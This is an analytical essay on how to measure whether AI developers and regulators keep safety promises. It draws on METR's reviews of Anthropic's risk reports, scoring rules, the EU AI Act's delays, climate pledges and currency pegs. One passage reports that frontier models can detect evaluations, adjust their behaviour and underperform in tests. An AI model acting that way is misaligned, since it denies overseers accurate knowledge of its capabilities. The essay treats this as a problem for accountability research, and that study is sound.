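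For the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Anthropic ranked first overall and led in five areas. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole did badly on existential threats. The same week, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described a third-party review, probably the same index, which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

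Experts can use their judgement where a checklist would miss the point, but they are grading safety in general, not whether developers kept their promises. The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human kept the final decision. An expert can reasonably lower a grade over this, but someone scoring promises would first have to establish whether Anthropic had promised not to allow such a use.

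Graders also disagree, and an average grade doesn't show by how much. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a single analyst's ratings of AI governance, but cites V-Dem as a better model. A safety index could follow V-Dem, which combines many experts' ratings of countries' governance and estimates how far the experts differ.

A limited search up to December 2026 found no current scorecard for the commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The White House scores are a poor substitute. They leave out seven of the 16 companies, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, because those seven didn't sign the White House commitments. They also predate most of the safety frameworks' revisions. Anyone could score whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether it followed the framework often requires access to the company, so a Seoul scorecard should rate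 the two separately.

### METR and the August risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had that kind of access at Anthropic in 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress.

METR could also read the private version of the report, which expressed less certainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been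 more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's sentence was defensible on its central estimate alone. But a reader would probably have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was comfortably short of the threshold, when its own staff thought they might be past it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

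METR published a broader assessment the same day. Most of its team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The speedup was 1.9 times on an index that combines many benchmarks, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The evidence therefore cannot settle a dispute over whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2, which is a weakness of the threshold as much as of Anthropic's report.

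Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. The terms were worse for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review of another section of the same report. The reviewers worked from the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

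METR's criticism is more informative because METR doesn't always find fault. Forecasters would have no reason to change their minds if an evaluator approved everything or nothing. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) broadly agreed with Anthropic but disputed some of the supporting claims. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version.

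Even so, METR can only provide information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* lists three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe a company's conduct, a competent body can require the company to justify it, and that body can impose consequences. METR's work partly met the first condition, but METR has no power to impose consequences.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its public position within days of METR's assessment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, describes how the change began in a November essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Early that month, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest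 sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on observations of current ones. The timing doesn't show that METR prompted the change, because Anthropic had already warned that it was close to the threshold.

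Suppose forecasters had been asked in June whether Anthropic would cross this threshold in 2026. If the company's own statement decided the answer, the question resolved to yes on 10 November. If the rule required observed acceleration, the question would still be open by Anthropic's account, though METR thought a crossing plausible as early as July. The same forecasts would score very differently depending on which rule the organiser had chosen.

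"Observe or expect" is useful as a safety rule because a company that waits for proof may act too late, but it is hard to score because outsiders can't check what a company expects. A developer could declare a threshold met early to look cautious, or delay the declaration by lowering its expectations. In this case the declaration did not obviously benefit Anthropic, because a doubled pace brings its promise to delay a highly capable model closer to taking effect. That promise applies only if the company also has a clear lead.

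Outsiders had misjudged the pace too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Someone who made the same mistake about Developer A's trigger might have judged its honesty perfectly and still predicted badly whether it would delay a release.

### Calibration and the Brier score

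Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a probability of 0.6 happen about 60 per cent of the time. To test this, a researcher groups the forecasts by probability and compares the average probability in each group with the share of promises in that group that developers kept.

Suppose a panel gives ten promises a 0.6 chance each, and developers keep four. The panel was too trusting. Its Brier score, averaged over the ten promises (lower is better), is

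(4 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.28.

If the panel had said 0.4 each time, it would have scored

(4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24.

The difference of 0.04 is the square of the panel's error, which was 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. The remaining 0.24 is the lowest score anyone could get by giving all ten promises the same probability.

A panel can beat 0.24 only by telling stronger promises from weaker ones. Suppose it gives five promises a 0.6 chance and developers keep three of them, and it gives the other five a 0.2 chance and developers keep one. The panel is again perfectly calibrated, but its score is now 0.20. This ability to discriminate is more useful than calibration alone to a regulator deciding which developers to watch, because a panel that gives every promise the average success rate is calibrated but gives the regulator no information about any particular company.

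### Promises that were revised first

These calculations assume that each promise was either kept or broken. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before declaring any trigger, which fits neither description.

Imagine 100 promises like Developer A's, and suppose that events match the forecasters' probabilities exactly. In 50 cases the trigger never occurs. In the other 50, developers have already revised ten promises, break 12 and keep 28. The success rate then depends on the rule for counting:

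| Rule | Calculation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| A revised promise counts as not kept | 28 / 50 | 0.56 |
| Revised promises drop out | 28 / 40 | 0.70 |
| A revised promise counts as kept, since nobody broke the text in force | 38 / 50 | 0.76 |
| Untriggered promises count as kept too | 88 / 100 | 0.88 |

Forecasters who put belief in compliance at 0.56 were exactly right, because that figure is the probability that a policy both survives and is honoured. A researcher who used the third rule would conclude that their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Developers will prefer the fourth rule, because it would let 88 of the 100 truthfully say they had never violated their policy.

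The first rule can be unfair. A developer that discovers a badly worded threshold ought to fix it, and a scorer who punished every change would reward companies for leaving outdated policies alone. One solution is to save the original text and check whether the developer did everything it would have required. If a developer rewrites its promise but still withholds the model as the original text required, the scorer can count the promise as kept.

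Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research on 8 July, a week before the date to which the August report's risk estimates apply. A researcher scoring a forecast made in the spring would have to test the July evidence against the spring wording, which might give a different result from the new wording.

### How few cases there are

Ten promises are too few to show much. If each had a 0.6 chance of being kept, developers would still keep four or fewer about one time in six, so the panel in the example may have been unlucky. With 24 promises, the gap between 0.6 and 0.4 would be two standard errors, which is roughly the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously. It would take 48 promise-years to produce 24 cases if the trigger chance is 0.5 a year, as it is for Developer A's promise, and 480 if it is 0.05.

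Even that assumes the cases are independent. If one company's release leads five rivals to abandon their promises in the same month, the researcher has evidence about a single episode of competition rather than separate evidence about each rival's character.

The real record so far is tiny. The clearest cases described in earlier sections are these:

| Promise or goal | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
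| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Withdrawn in February 2026, before any declared trigger | Revised |
| Anthropic: test models at fixed intervals | One round finished three days late | Broken, trivially |
| Anthropic: match its bug bounty's findings by 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Kept, though only a goal |
| OpenAI: hold back a Critical model until safeguards suffice | Delayed parts of Astra's development and release | Kept, on OpenAI's judgement |

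The companies judged all four cases themselves. Only the last involved a promise that was expensive to keep and still in force when its trigger condition was met, and one case can't show whether forecasters are calibrated.

The developers' record can't refute the sceptics either. Someone who expects developers to keep their commitments only until a rival is six months ahead would have predicted most of it. As with the peso, their distrust will look excessive until a rival gets that far ahead.

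Revision risk is easier to test, because a forecast about it doesn't have to wait for a trigger. At the end of each year, anyone with a saved copy of a published safety framework can check whether a given clause is still there. Ten clauses in each of five companies' frameworks would give 50 results a year, though a company that rewrites its whole framework would change many of them at once. Researchers could learn within a year or two whether forecasters predict revisions well, long before they could learn the same about promises under pressure.

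## Applying the measures to regulators, and what climate policy has already tried

Governments also make promises about AI. They set start dates for rules, announce penalties for breaking them and require developers to test their models. Doubting these promises can lead people to doubt the companies' promises too, because a developer gives up more by holding back if it expects no regulator to restrain its rivals.

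### Why laws are easier to check but harder to predict

A law has most of the features that company policies lack. Anyone can read what it requires, when each rule starts and which authority will enforce it, and lawmakers can change it only through a public procedure that usually takes months. Forecasters can check whether a rule started on time without relying on the word of whoever promised it.

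But no single board controls a government's promise. The politicians who made it may lose an election before it falls due, courts may strike it down, and companies can lobby against it. Regulators can also fail to enforce a rule after it takes effect. A survey organiser should therefore ask forecasters how likely the rule is to apply on the stated date and, if it does, how likely the authority is to penalise a company that breaks it. Answers of 0.6 and 0.5 imply only a 0.3 chance that a company would be penalised for doing what the rule prohibits.

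### The AI Act's moving dates

The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and allows "high-risk" uses only if companies meet certain requirements. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models that frontier developers train. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2025) set out the original timetable, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current one.

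| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems of listed types | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay began with technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write them for high-risk systems by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026.

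By July 2025 lawyers were openly discussing a "stop the clock" measure to delay the EU AI Act. Andrews reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a delay looked more likely after national governments and the Commission's technology chief supported one (*Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*). In August, Bertuzzi wrote that the uncertainty had left companies in limbo and given opponents of the rules a chance to lobby (*Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, 2025).

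On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay. Under the first version, described in IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the rules for listed types of system would start six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and guidance existed, and no later than December 2027. That would have let the Commission decide when its own commitment took effect, as AI developers do with their thresholds. Two EU data protection bodies warned against making the rules depend so heavily on the standards. The final text sets fixed dates, which are much easier to forecast.

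The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, predicted that lawmakers would probably accept the delay because it changed the timing of the rules but not their content. On 28 April 2026, negotiations collapsed after 12 hours. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, asked whether companies should stop counting on an extension and start treating the August deadline as real. Nine days later negotiators reached a deal, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Parliament approved it in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the national governments' final approval on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules it postponed were due to apply.

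Kennedys was right, but we can't score its forecast because "likely" doesn't specify a probability. If the firm meant 0.6, its Brier score is 0.16, and if it meant 0.95, its score is 0.0025. Modulos, a compliance vendor, came closer to a usable forecast when it gave rough probabilities for four possible paths after the April collapse. A panel that answered the same question every month from July 2025 would have shown whether belief in the original date declined gradually or fell when the Commission made its proposal, and how much the April collapse restored it.

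Two facts weaken the postponement as evidence against the EU's resolve. First, the missing standards were a real obstacle, so forecasters may have doubted the EU's ability to start on time more than its will. Second, the EU did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers, which are the rules that matter most to frontier developers. A survey that asked only whether "the AI Act" would be delayed would not have separated these duties from the postponed ones.

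The new dates may not hold either. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only gained time. If companies expect another delay, they have less reason to prepare, and regulators would then face an unprepared industry in late 2027. Those companies would play the same role as the houses in the flood-plain problem.

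### Will the regulators act?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, restrict sales and impose fines, as The EU AI Act Newsletter explained beforehand. In May, the Manifold market *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* gave a 63 per cent chance of formal action against a leading AI company in 2026. But a publicly announced request for information would count as formal action, just as a fine would. The estimate also came from only 11 traders, who had bet a total of 227 units of play money, and one of them was unsure which Chinese companies the question covered.

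Two other questions, listed as related on Manifold's *When will the third draft of the EU AI Act Codes*, come closer to measuring credibility. Traders gave a 35 per cent chance that one of the original signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models would violate it by the end of 2027. They gave a 78 per cent chance that the EU would fine a company if it violated the code.

For a regulator, the 78 per cent is the equivalent of belief in compliance, but its meaning depends on who decides that a violation has occurred. Suppose only the Commission's finding counts, and the Commission detects and pursues three in ten violations. Traders could then be right to price the contract at 78 cents even though the Commission would fine only 0.3 × 0.78, or 23 per cent, of all violators. An organiser who wants to know whether companies fear the law should have someone other than the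 regulator judge whether a violation occurred.

### A state law that enforces companies' own promises

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, ties companies' safety promises to the state's promise to enforce them. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to follow it. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent.

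The law also leaves developers free to rewrite their frameworks, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose it raises the chance that Developer A honours a promise still in force from 0.7 to 0.8. Suppose it also makes the company's lawyers nervous about expensive promises, so that revision risk rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Belief in compliance is then

(1 − 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.56,

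exactly as it was without the law. A researcher who asked only about overall belief would conclude that SB 53 had done nothing, when it had made the promise both stronger and less likely to last.

Enforcement is hard to predict because the attorney general is elected and can choose which cases to bring. A year without a case could mean that every developer followed its framework or that the state ignored violations. Forecasters should therefore estimate how likely the attorney general is to bring a case if an independent reviewer reports a clear violation.

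### Asking experts about climate pledges

Climate researchers have worked on a very similar problem for years. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets for cutting emissions and face no formal punishment for missing them. AI developers' voluntary commitments work in much the same way.

Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) surveyed 829 people from more than 150 countries between September 2020 and January 2021. Of these, 599 had represented governments at UN climate talks and 230 were scientists who had written or reviewed reports for the UN's climate panel. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate how confident they were that their own country would honour its current pledge, and a second scale to rate how ambitious the pledge was, given the country's economic strength. They also rated a list of other major emitters.

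UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* compares the climate pledges of nine emitters and finds that Europe's are both the most ambitious and the most credible, while those of the United States and Brazil are the least credible. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than any other factor tested. The expected damage from climate change and the size of the fossil fuel industry explained little.

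Respondents who rated their country's pledge as ambitious also tended to expect the country to keep it. But when the researchers replaced those ratings with an independent estimate of what each country would have to do to limit warming to 1.5°C, more ambitious pledges were less credible. This may be because the same person gave both ratings in the first comparison, so a generally optimistic respondent would have rated both highly.

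Whichever result is right, a credibility figure should be reported with a measure of ambition. Suppose Developer C promises only to publish an annual safety report, and forecasters put the probability that it will comply at 0.95. It would rank far above Developer A, at 0.56, even though Developer A has made the more ambitious promise to withhold a product. Publishing such a ranking could lead developers to promise less. Fransen and Meckling (2026), in *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, interviewed 40 policymakers and experts and found that concern for credibility can lead governments to pledge less.

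Negotiators were much more optimistic than scientists about their own country's pledge, except in non-OECD Asian countries. When both groups rated other countries, the gap shrank and often disappeared. Negotiators may know more about what their government can deliver, or they may be loyal to it, and the survey can't separate these explanations. An AI panel could ask employees of each developer to rate their own company and its rivals. If Developer A's staff rated their company 0.8 and staff elsewhere rated it 0.5, the organiser should publish both figures. Later results could show which group was right.

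The survey has other weaknesses. The 47 per cent response rate counts only people known to have opened the questionnaire, so nobody knows how many ignored the invitation. "Confident" on a five-point scale is not a probability, so it can't be properly scored against later emissions data. In Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, Lumkowsky attributes the poor American rating partly to timing, because most respondents were judging a 2016 pledge under a president who opposed it. A country's rating can therefore mostly reflect its current government. Fei Teng, in a comment summarised in Tsinghua University's *Editor's notes*, thought that respondents who rated poorer countries highly might have assumed that richer ones would help to pay. In that case, the poorer countries' credibility depends on the richer countries' promises.

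### Rating the evidence behind a pledge

In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues judged how much confidence countries' net-zero targets deserved, rather than asking people whether they believed them. A country reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. For each target, they checked whether it was legally binding, whether a credible plan supported it, and whether existing policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade. They then rated their confidence in the target as higher, lower or much lower.

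The sample of 35 targets covered every country with more than 0.1 per cent of global emissions. Dunning reports in *Without fully implementing net-zero pledges, the world will miss climate goals* that only 12 were legally binding. The European Union, Britain and New Zealand were among those that scored well, but about 90 per cent of the targets, including those of China and the United States, received one of the two worse ratings.

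Rogelj and colleagues then estimated how much the world would warm if countries kept only some of their promises.

| Promises that countries keep | Median warming |
|---|---|
| None beyond current policies | 2.6°C |
| Net-zero targets rated higher confidence | 2.4°C |
| Those rated lower confidence as well | 2.0°C |
| All net-zero targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all pledges for the next decade | 1.7°C |

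Promises beyond current policies would reduce warming by 0.9°C, but the well-supported targets account for only 0.2°C of that. The same approach could show how much of the expected safety benefit of AI commitments comes from poorly supported promises. The estimates are uncertain, since warming is 0.3 to 0.4°C higher in other models, and each row either includes a target as fully met or leaves it out, without assigning a probability that it will be met.

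Other researchers might also choose different criteria. An earlier framework from the London School of Economics (LSE) scored G20 countries on eight factors, including their record of meeting commitments and whether they had reversed policies. *Global implications of uncertainty in China's climate policy delivery*, a 2026 study, notes that there is no standard way to assess policy credibility and that indices built to compare countries suit China poorly.

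The AI Act shows how a checklist can go wrong. Its August 2026 deadline was legally binding, so the Act would have scored well on the first criterion, but lawmakers moved the deadline. The third criterion, near-term progress, would have worked better, because the standards bodies had missed their first deadline more than a year before the rules were due to start. Rogelj and colleagues themselves warn that neither a law nor a plan guarantees that a country will meet its target.

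### Inferring credibility from carbon prices

In the EU's emissions trading system, power stations and factories need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU issues fewer allowances each year. Companies can save unused allowances for later, so an allowance is worth more today if companies expect a shortage in ten or twenty years. They will expect one only if they believe the EU will keep reducing the supply.

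The EU carbon price rose from below €10 in 2017 to around €80 in 2022. Sitarz, Pahle and colleagues investigated why in *EU carbon prices signal high policy credibility and farsighted actors* (2024). They ran two versions of a model of the European electricity and industry sectors. In one, companies foresaw the supply of emission allowances decades ahead. In the other, they looked only ten years ahead and revised their plans every five years.

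Before 2018, actual prices were closer to the short-sighted version, but the prices of €20–30 in 2019–20 and €70–90 in 2021–22 fitted the far-sighted one. A 2018 EU reform had only a limited effect on the total supply of allowances, so it could not explain the first rise if companies had stayed short-sighted. Sitarz and colleagues infer that the reform convinced companies the EU was serious, giving them a reason to plan further ahead. The second rise also reflected a much tighter limit on emissions.

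They tested speculation as a rival explanation. If outside investors had bought 5 per cent of the allowances at auction, roughly in line with their estimated holdings, the price in 2025 would have risen by less than €10. In another scenario, companies lost faith and became short-sighted again in 2025, and the price fell below €30.

But the model does not measure belief. It shows that companies behaved as if they were looking further ahead, which the researchers attribute to credibility. Joachim Hein of the German industry association BDI, quoted by Tired Earth, argued that carbon prices "don’t have much to do with policy credibility" and that companies were stocking up on allowances because they were uncertain about new laws. Pahle, one of the study's authors, acknowledged in a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) that a fall in the price can mean either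 that cutting emissions has become cheaper or that companies trust the long-term limit less.

Hermwille (2026), in *The Price of Uncertainty*, expressed the idea as a formula:

expected price = q × (price if the system survives) + (1 − q) × (price if it collapses),

where q is the probability that the system survives politically. On 11 February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested revising or postponing the system. The carbon price fell, and so did shares in Salzgitter and Heidelberg Materials, two companies that had invested heavily in cleaner production. Hermwille's chart shows falls of between 8.6 and 12.3 per cent. Cheaper allowances should help most heavy industry, so the fall in these shares suggests that investors were worried about projects that pay off only if carbon stays expensive.

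The formula is harder to apply to that winter's whole decline. The bank ING (2026) reported that allowances fell from above €92 in mid-January to below €70 at one point in February. If an allowance would be worth €100 in a system certain to survive and nothing after a collapse, q fell from about 0.92 to 0.70. But an EU official had suggested reducing the supply by 3.4 per cent a year instead of the planned 4.4. If traders expected this and it lowered the survival price to €80, q was still 70/80, or about 0.88. ING also attributed the decline to trade tensions over Greenland and to investment funds selling off record holdings.

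A price that depends on two unknowns can't reveal both, so the contract on Developer A's delay needs a second contract on the trigger. But the carbon price at least depends directly on the EU's promise, because an allowance is worth little unless the EU limits the supply. Anthropic's share price doesn't depend on its safety commitments in this way. A better measure would be the share price of a company that certifies high-risk AI systems and expects most of its revenue to begin when the AI Act's rules take effect. If its shares fell on rumours of another postponement, researchers would have some evidence that investors had believed the rules would start in December 2027.

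## Where the comparison with central banks fails

Economists designed these measures for central banks. AI developers differ from central banks in at least eight ways that either make belief in a safety promise harder to measure or change what a regulator or customer should conclude from the result.

### No monthly figure

Forecasters who misjudge a central bank soon find out from the monthly inflation figures. AI safety has no comparable figures, and developers keep some of their conduct secret. So a critic could fairly say that a survey about Developer A would only collect the panel's impressions of the company.

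Researchers can still record what a panel of forecasters believes about a company without knowing whether the belief is right. But if the forecasters have no figures to check their forecasts against, they could go on basing them on the company's reputation for years.

More disclosure would help. Anthropic shares the full versions of its Risk Reports with its regular staff, as Williams and Freund note, so the people who know most about its conduct also have the most reason to be loyal to it.

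But disclosure may have a limit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* contrasts advanced AI models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that some US courts use in sentencing. COMPAS is opaque because its workings are a trade secret, and forcing the maker to publish them would solve that. Recent frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and full access to their weights and training logs doesn't remove the problem. Statisticians who record prices to measure inflation don't face this problem.

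This affects Developer A's trigger more than its response. Outsiders could see whether the company released a model before the evaluator approved the safeguards, but they might never learn that the model had crossed the threshold if it performed below its ability in tests.

### Promises that are seldom tested

A central bank faces a test with every inflation report, while Developer A may face one test in a decade, or none. If the trigger has a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will not occur in ten years. In that case, the decade would provide no direct evidence of whether the company would withhold a model.

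Calm periods can also make sensible doubts look mistaken. Suppose investors think a country has a 10 per cent chance each year of cutting its currency's value by 40 per cent. They will want about four percentage points of extra interest to hold that currency. In every year without a devaluation, that extra interest looks too high. Even if the investors are exactly right about the risk, there is a 59 per cent chance of five such years in a row. Economists call this the peso problem, after the Mexican peso under its fixed exchange rate.

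Mexico's fixed rate was a currency peg, a promise to hold an exchange rate at or near a set level. A peg is a closer parallel to Developer A's promise than an inflation target is, because a peg either holds or breaks, while central banks often miss inflation targets by a little. A peg can also look sound until the day it breaks, and keeping it becomes more expensive as pressure on the currency grows.

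In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank promised to keep the euro from falling below 1.20 francs by buying unlimited amounts of foreign currency. It spent $199 billion defending this floor in 2012 alone, according to Treasury & Risk (2015). On 5 January 2015 its president, Thomas Jordan, called the floor "absolutely central". Ten days later the bank abandoned it, and the franc rose by as much as 41 per cent against the euro. In *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*, Jordan (2015) explained that the bank could have kept the floor only by permanently buying foreign currency in rapidly increasing amounts.

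Some investors then bet that Denmark's peg would be the next to break. The Danish central bank cut interest rates four times between 19 January and 5 February, and the finance ministry stopped selling government bonds (Central Bank News, 2015). Danmarks Nationalbank's *Foreign Exchange and Liquidity and Monthly Balance Sheet, February 2015* (2015) records that the bank bought 274.9 billion kroner of foreign currency in two months. That raised its reserves by almost 15 per cent of GDP. The bank didn't need to intervene in the second half of February, and the peg held.

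Surveys gave no warning of the Swiss break. None of the 22 economists Bloomberg polled between 9 and 14 January expected the floor to be abandoned in 2015. But an economist who saw a 20 per cent chance of that would still have said they expected the floor to stay. The results might have been quite different if Bloomberg had asked for probabilities.

Option prices did show doubt about the floor, but researchers disagree about how much. *The discontinuation of the EUR/CHF minimum exchange rate in January 2015* (Funke, Loermann and Moessner, 2017) and *Financial Markets’ Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor* (Jermann, 2016) both use euro-franc options to estimate the chance that the floor would be gone three months later. The table gives their estimates.

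| Period | Funke and colleagues | Jermann |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2012, with the franc pressing against the floor | Close to 50% | About 10% |
| August 2014 | Between 15% and 35% | 5% |
| The last weeks before the break | 45–50% | About 20% |

The method probably explains much of the gap. Funke and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the option prices and measured the share of the area under each curve that fell below 1.20. When the exchange rate is at 1.20, about half the area under a smooth curve centred there falls below the floor, almost regardless of what traders think of the central bank. Over the life of the floor, the exchange rate alone accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in their six-month estimates. Jermann built the floor into the model, which avoids this problem but requires assumptions about where the franc would have gone without the floor.

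The Swiss record also shows how hard it is to check such doubts. For the period from October 2012 to November 2014, Funke and colleagues put the chance of the floor breaking within a month at 5 to 25 per cent. Even at a constant 5 per cent, the floor had only about a one in four chance of lasting those 26 months. A researcher checking in November 2014 would therefore have had some reason to call traders too gloomy, but the floor broke seven weeks later. Bloomberg (2015) reported in February that forward rates (prices agreed now for exchanging currency later) showed that some traders still thought Denmark's peg would fail, but it held.

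The best reply to all this is that AI developers' promises are now being tested more often. OpenAI first wrote its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company rated every model before Astra below the top level for cyber capabilities. But in 2026 it tightened controls in June as its models neared the top level for biology, slowed Astra in August, and held back another release in September. A few more years like 2026 would produce a usable record.

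They would mostly be mild tests, though. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported Astra's release about a month after the pause. The Swiss floor survived a far harder test in 2012. Jermann's estimates suggest that the bank's heavy buying made traders more confident in the floor, but the bank still abandoned it less than three years later. Forecasters who see a developer accept a month's delay learn little about what it would do if the delay looked likely to last a year.

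### Who can rewrite the promise

Denmark's government chose the peg in 1982, and later governments have kept it with broad support in parliament. The central bank sets interest rates to defend it. In *Danmarks Nationalbank's monetary policy*, Rohde (2017), the bank's governor, told Swiss lawmakers that giving up the peg "was never an option". The Swiss National Bank, by contrast, set its floor itself, and its Governing Board removed it. Two cases can't show that this difference decided which commitment lasted, and the governor of a peg that survived has good reason to describe its survival as certain. But like the Swiss National Bank, Developer A can cancel its promise without anyone else's consent.

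Central banks have some freedom of this kind too. The Federal Reserve chose its own 2 per cent figure, and in 2020 it changed its strategy to allow some extra inflation after earlier shortfalls. But the difference is large, because developers rewrite their promises more often and sometimes just as those promises start to bind. On 18 August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework. Eleven days earlier, it had announced that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level for cyber risk. The rewrite may well be an improvement, because the first real test of a rule shows what is wrong with it. Outsiders can't know whether the changes will strengthen or weaken the framework until the company publishes them.

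Forecasters can allow for this by estimating revision risk separately. Taking away a developer's power to revise its promise may not make the promise much more credible, however. Suppose a law required an outside body to approve any change, and revision risk fell from 0.2 to 0.05. If Developer A still honoured a promise in force with probability 0.7, belief in compliance would rise from 0.56 to 0.67. But a company that would have revised its promise might now break it instead. If every such company did, belief would stay at 0.56. The law might still be worth having, since violations are easier to see and punish than revisions.

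### Promises that depend on rivals

Developer A can lose customers to a less careful competitor, but the Danish central bank faces no such risk because no other institution issues Danish kroner. If Developer A's promise depends on what its competitors do, a measure of Developer A's credibility alone may mean very little.

Central banks' decisions also depend on what other central banks do. Rohde explained that a country can keep a peg only if it follows the monetary policy of the country or bloc it is pegged to. The Swiss floor ended a week before the European Central Bank met to discuss buying bonds on a large scale. Analysts expected the purchases to weaken the euro and put more pressure on the franc. A survey about the floor should have asked economists what they expected the Swiss bank to do if the European bank bought the bonds. The scenarios for Developer A set a similar condition by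 specifying how many months ahead a rival is.

Scenarios work less well when promises depend on each other. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards but now starts from weaker ones, and will add to them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. If every developer adopted that policy, they could all stay with weaker safeguards without breaking a promise, or all move to stronger ones.

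A panel should therefore also estimate joint outcomes. Suppose Developer A's closest rival makes the same promise, and forecasters also give the rival a 0.56 chance of complying. If both triggers occur and the two companies decide independently, the chance that both hold back is 0.56 × 0.56, or 0.31. If they would always make the same choice, the chance is 0.56. Separate surveys of the two companies would give the same results in both cases.

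Some rivals are also much harder to forecast than others. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A panel that knows the American companies well may know little about how a Chinese developer or its government would respond to a pause.

### What belief does to conduct

When people believe a central bank, its promise becomes easier to keep. Rohde said that market forces normally hold the krone near its official rate without any intervention, because traders expect it to return there. Over time the peg also restrained wages and prices. By contrast, Jermann notes that an exchange-rate floor nobody trusts attracts money from abroad, which forces the central bank to buy more foreign currency and could make the policy very expensive. A central bank can therefore welcome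 almost any rise in its credibility.

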